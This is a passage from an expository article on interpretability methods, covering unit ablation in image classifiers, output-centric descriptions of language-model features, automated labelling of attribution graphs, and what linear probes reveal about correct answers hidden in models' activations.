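It is less clear what these results imply about parts. Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes only, so their results may not apply to units selective for other features. But strong pressure against class selectivity also affects part detectors. Suppose a unit responds equally to the wheels of planes, cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and to nothing else. If its mean activation is 1 for each of these three classes and 0 for the other seven, its selectivity is (1 − 2/9)/(1 + 2/9), or 0.64. A network whose mean selectivity is about 0.01 can have very few units like that. Such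 a network could still keep the same information in combinations of units, and Leavitt and Morcos looked for these. The most selective combinations they found were also less selective than in ordinary networks, except in the last two convolutional layers, where selectivity had hardly changed.

### When removing a unit changes little

Removing a meaningful unit may have little effect, because other units may compensate for its loss. In the three-detector network, removing the ear detector lowers the share of recognised cats by 25.6 points. In the nine-detector version, which requires a majority of five, removing the same detector lowers the share by only 3.6 points, from 98.0% to 94.4%, even though the detector responds to the same ears in both networks. Leavitt and Morcos make the same objection to earlier ablation studies, whose results they describe as conflicting.

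Removing units in groups reduces this problem. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, divided each layer's units into 16 groups of equal size, based on how selective the units were for a class and how active they were on average. They removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. They tested 50 ImageNet classes with AlexNet and 8 with VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101.

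In all four networks, removing the group of units that were both most selective and most active did the most damage, while selectivity alone predicted the damage poorly. For "bookcase", removing this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct class's rank by almost 300 places. For "junco", a small bird, removing a group from any layer lowered it by no more than 60. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a weak relationship between selectivity and damage because they averaged over selective units with high and low activity. However, activity matters partly because of the method, since setting a very active unit to zero changes the next layer's input more than doing the same to a nearly inactive one.

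They also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise a class from each group's activations. The probes did well both with units that were more active for the class and with units that were more active for everything else. Removing the second kind did not affect how well the network recognised the class. A group of units can therefore contain enough information to identify a bird without the network using that information to predict "bird".

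The value used to replace a unit's output can also change the result. Morcos and colleagues compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average activation, and found that the average harmed performance more in networks trained on CIFAR-10. This is probably because zero is a normal value for a unit that is usually inactive, while the average makes it weakly active on every picture. Another option is to use the unit's value on a randomly chosen picture, which avoids values the unit never takes. If an effect appears with only one kind of replacement, it may come from the replacement rather than from the loss of the unit's information.

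More recent results on removing face units and other category-selective units are also mixed, perhaps because the studies measured different things. Ablation studies should therefore report at least the change for each class, the number of units removed, the value that replaced their activations, and the effect of removing equally active units chosen at random.

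## The same question in language models

A language model reads a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and at every position it computes a score, or logit, for each of them. Suppose a unit is active just before the word "Austin". The unit may respond to something in the text, such as a mention of Texas, or it may follow the model's prediction of "Austin". As long as the model predicts the text correctly, the unit's activity is consistent with both explanations.

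Most recent work on this question studies sparse autoencoder features as well as units. A feature has an activation, which depends on the text so far, and a direction, which it adds to the layer's activations when it is active. Researchers can describe a feature by the texts that activate it or by its effect on the next token, and the two descriptions may differ.

### Features of the input, the processing and the output

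*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys how networks might combine features into more complex structures. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest dividing features into three kinds, by comparison with the sensory, internal and motor areas of nervous systems. Input features represent properties of the data, such as "apple" or "red area on green background". Features of intermediate processing represent intermediate results, such as "food and hunger". Output features represent what the network is about to do, such as "reach arm" or "open mouth".

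One layer of a network may contain features of the input, the processing and the output. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that some features are hard to interpret because people look for their meaning in the input when the features belong to the processing or the output. In these terms, a unit that follows the prediction "bird" is an output feature, and the only mistake is calling it a "bird detector".

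The division may also explain why the direction that best predicts a model's behaviour is sometimes not the best one for changing it. In a hypothetical example, a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's activations to those of the current token, giving tᵢ + A·tᵢ₋₁. If v is the direction for toxic content, the current token's toxicity appears along v and the previous token's along Av. A classifier trained only on prompts that end in harmless words would learn Av and might predict toxic replies well. But if the next word depends mainly on the current token, removing Av would change little. Similarly, a direction that predicts correct answers might play little part in producing them.

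### Three ways to describe a feature

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of evidence for a feature's meaning. A second language model turned each kind of evidence into a short description.

- MaxAct, the usual method, uses the texts that activate the feature most strongly. It is the counterpart of looking at a unit's top pictures.
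- VocabProj (vocabulary projection) multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix W that turns the model's final activations into logits, after the usual rescaling: w = W·LayerNorm(v). The result has one number for each token. The second model sees the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers.
- TokenChange runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then again with the feature held at a high value. The second model sees the tokens whose logits changed most.

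VocabProj resembles reading a last-layer unit's weights for each class in an image classifier. In earlier layers it is only an approximation, because it ignores what later layers do with the feature. TokenChange includes those layers, but it measures the feature's effect when the feature is unusually strong.

The companion blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a feature that is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". It promotes the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The feature apparently responds to events and raises the probability of words for time, as in "election year". Another feature is active on texts about business and competition and promotes words related to war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

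Both descriptions of such a feature can be correct. An ear detector in an image classifier likewise both responds to ears and raises the score for "cat". So a strong effect on the output is not evidence against a feature detecting something in the input.

### How well the descriptions work

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. In the input-based evaluation, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly on average than the other five.

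In the output-based evaluation, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They do the same with two other features chosen at random. A language model judge then reads the feature's description and has to pick which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The table shows the share of descriptions that passed, averaged over layers, for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B and for single neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. The Gemma features come from the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer adds to.

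| Evidence for the description | Gemma features, input test | Gemma features, output test | Llama neurons, input test | Llama neurons, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6% | 49.2% | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| VocabProj | 50.1% | 56.5% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| TokenChange | 44.7% | 54.9% | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three kinds of evidence together | 66.6% | 64.9% | 86.2% | 41.8% |
| The three descriptions joined | 57.7% | 66.9% | 84.9% | 44.6% |

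The gap is clearest in the neurons. MaxAct descriptions passed the input test 85.6% of the time but did little better than guessing on the output test. Even the output-based descriptions passed that test only 45.8% of the time, perhaps because one neuron changes the text too little for a judge to notice.

Combining the evidence helped most with the Gemma features, where it beat the best single method by 10 points on the input test and 8 on the output test. It did not help with neurons on the output test. MaxAct does not always do worse than VocabProj and TokenChange on that test. For residual-stream features in Llama-3.1 8B, its descriptions passed 71.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for VocabProj and 72.0% for TokenChange.

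The input test does not measure recall or false alarms, and a feature can pass even if it responds to only one of the five sentences. But a feature that stays at zero on all ten sentences fails, which probably explains why VocabProj scored only 18.2% on the Llama-3.1 8B features. Neurons are seldom exactly zero, so even a useless description of one would pass about half the time. The input scores for neurons and features are therefore not comparable.

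Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a broader version of the input description, for another 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13 they had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the two kinds probably disagree more often in general than in this sample.

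The tokens a feature promotes or suppresses in the output can also reveal what activates it. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma features that had not been active on any text in a reference collection and wrote prompts based on those tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of those in the MLP layers (the layers that contain the neurons). In most of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Many features thus seem to respond to the same words they affect in the output, which makes it harder to tell whether they follow the input or the output.

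In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that explanations from Delphi, an automated tool, fail 38% of the time, and they list this kind of error, misidentified output features, among the causes. They built an agent that could run its own causal experiments, but its explanations scored no better than Delphi's.

### "Texas" and "say Texas"

The instructions for some automated tools now include this distinction. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used the language model GPT-5 mini to label attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced one another and the predicted token. Researchers usually have to group related features by hand, which can take an hour or two per graph.

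For each feature, GPT-5 mini receives five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes and suppresses. The instructions describe input features, output features and "abstract/middle" features. A feature that is active on the word "Texas" itself should be named "Texas". One that is active on small words such as "in" or "the" just before "Texas" should be named "say Texas", but only when the evidence is consistent. These two kinds of feature must stay in separate groups.

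This rule does not fully separate the text from the prediction, because it relies partly on the next word in the example texts, which corresponds to the true label. A feature that is active before "Texas" may follow the actual next word or the model's prediction, and the two are the same whenever the model is right. The tokens that the feature promotes provide some further evidence, but they do not show how it behaves when the model is wrong. A tester could check this by applying the four-group test to positions in a text, grouped by whether the next word is "Texas" and whether the model predicts it. Language models often predict the wrong next token, so there would be plenty of errors to examine.

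GPT-5 mini also receives the model's three most likely predictions when it groups the features, so the group names are not independent of those predictions. Repeating the grouping without the predictions would be useful.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In 97 of them, the method found a group of features for the intermediate state or country. In two others the features were there but the method missed them, and in one they were absent from the graph. Setting a group to zero made the correct capital less likely and doubling it made the capital more likely, whether or not the model had originally answered the prompt correctly.

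The result for the wrong answers suggests that the model had often found the right state before predicting the wrong city, much as a bird-head unit can be active on a bird that the network classifies as a van. Because the result comes from changing the features, it is also evidence that the model uses them.

The method did much worse with arithmetic. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers in two parallel ways, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the result. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described any such mechanism. About 65% were named for digits or symbols in the prompt, and 29% for numbers in the output. Yet when a model was prompted separately to pick a group's feature out of ten, it succeeded 87% of the time. A high score on this test shows that the features in a group belong together, but it doesn't show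 that the group's name explains what they do.

### Correct answers inside a model that answers wrongly

Several studies, most of them using linear probes, have compared a model's activations on right and wrong answers. Some probes predict whether the model's answer is right, and others predict the right answer itself.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes of the first kind on four language models and ten datasets. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes worked best at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUC at those tokens was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best method based on the model's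 output probabilities.

A probe trained on one dataset seldom outperformed the output probabilities on another, unless the two tasks needed similar skills. This is evidence against a single feature for "my answer is true" that the model uses for every task.

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. This raised accuracy on every task they tested, in some cases by 30 to 40 points. The largest gains were on questions the model did not tend to answer correctly, including those where it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Choosing the most common answer fails on these questions by definition, so some improvement over that method is guaranteed. They also tested a random choice among the 30 answers, which is a fairer comparison.

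A probe may also succeed by recognising easy questions. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Cencerrado and colleagues, who trained probes on the activations just after the question, before the model had written anything. These probes predicted success on trivia better than chance but did less well on mathematics. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty in models that pass a text through the same layers repeatedly. Across questions, activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions based on question difficulty, answer length and the model's confidence. They could still help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. That comparison holds difficulty fixed, just as comparing pictures with the same label holds the class fixed.

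Probes of the second kind produce more surprising results. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with about 50 possible answers. In one condition, the model chose correctly 25.5% of the time. When it chose wrongly, a probe on the final layer predicted the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy, about 37 times chance. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge as how much more a model encodes than it expresses. In the most extreme case it reports, the model's internal scores identify the correct answer perfectly, but the model is unlikely to generate that answer even once in repeated attempts.

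Chance may be too low a standard for the first of these results, because a model's wrong answer can help a probe predict the right one. If a model always gave a number one too high, a probe could find the right number by subtracting one from the model's answer. The fairer baseline is how well a probe can predict the right answer from the wrong one alone.

Activations can also match a model's wrong answer instead of the truth. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) uses artificial grade-school maths problems in which the model has to compute several quantities in order. Its probes use the activations to predict whether a quantity is necessary and ready to compute. When the model computed the wrong quantity, the probes had usually classified it as ready, sometimes before the model wrote the first step. Some of this match is a selection effect, since the researchers looked only at quantities that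 the model had wrongly chosen.

### What a probe can work out for itself

None of these results shows that a single unit encodes the truth. A probe adds up evidence from a whole layer, and each unit may contribute very little. Suppose 400 units are each only 0.1 standard deviations more active on correct answers than on wrong ones, and vary independently. Each unit alone has an AUC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing, so none would pass a reasonable test as a detector of correct answers. But their sum differs between correct and wrong answers by 0.1 × √400 = 2 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.92, the same as the probe's result on mathematics.

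A probe can also calculate an answer that the model never computed. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the correct result of a calculation even when the model's answer was wrong, but notes that the probes may have learned to calculate it from the numbers in the question.

It is easy to see how. Suppose one unit's activation equals the first number, a, and another's equals the second, b. A linear probe can give each possible sum s the score

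s·(a + b) − s²/2,

which is highest when s = a + b. For 3 + 5, the score is 32 for 8 and 31.5 for both 7 and 9. The probe is right every time, yet the two units only represent the numbers in the question, and nothing in the network has added them.

The same objection applies to image classifiers, including the ResNet-18 whose last layer Hu and colleagues translated into CLIP's activations. A tester making a claim about one unit has to measure that unit's activation on right and wrong answers. If the claim is that the model represents the right answer along some direction, the tester should change the activations along that direction and see whether the output changes accordingly. The tester can also run the same probe on an early layer, before the model could have computed the answer. If the probe does equally well there, it is probably computing the answer itself.

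### Where the comparison with image classifiers holds and fails

At a single position in a text, a language model is much like a classifier. The true next word can affect an activation only through the text before it, because that word is not yet part of the model's input. Grouping positions by predicted token produces the same selection effect, which should again be stronger in layers closer to the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj descriptions passed the output test more often in later layers. This is consistent with the selection effect, although VocabProj is also more exact in those layers.

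The comparison fails once the model writes more than one token. A classifier's prediction cannot affect its units, but a language model adds each token it generates to the text and reads it on the next step. A feature that is active on "Hartford" after the model has written it may be an input feature that responds to that word. The best probes in the study by Orgad and colleagues used the activations at this point, so they may reflect how the model processes an answer it has already written. Probes at the end of the question avoid this problem, but their AUC for Mistral-7b-instruct was lower, at 0.76 on trivia and 0.72 on mathematics. To test whether a feature follows a prediction, the tester should record its activation before the predicted token enters the text.

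For a language model, too, "true" can mean either what the training text contains or what is factually correct. An image label is meant to describe what the picture shows, though it is sometimes wrong, whereas the next word in a training text is only what somebody wrote. If many people repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts it can be correct about the text while being factually wrong. Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely words may override those favouring true ones. A tester therefore has to decide whether to compare a feature with the actual next word or with the factually correct answer.

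Finally, a feature may relate to words that come much later than the next one. Patel and colleagues gave a model the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and it predicted "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the text did not mention water. The model's full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers take this as a sign that the model was planning ahead, but the features might also have responded to the text itself, since a road that follows something named "North" is quite likely to follow a river. Comparing the features with the next token alone could not distinguish the two explanations. A tester would need several continuations of the same text, some that mention a river and some that do not.
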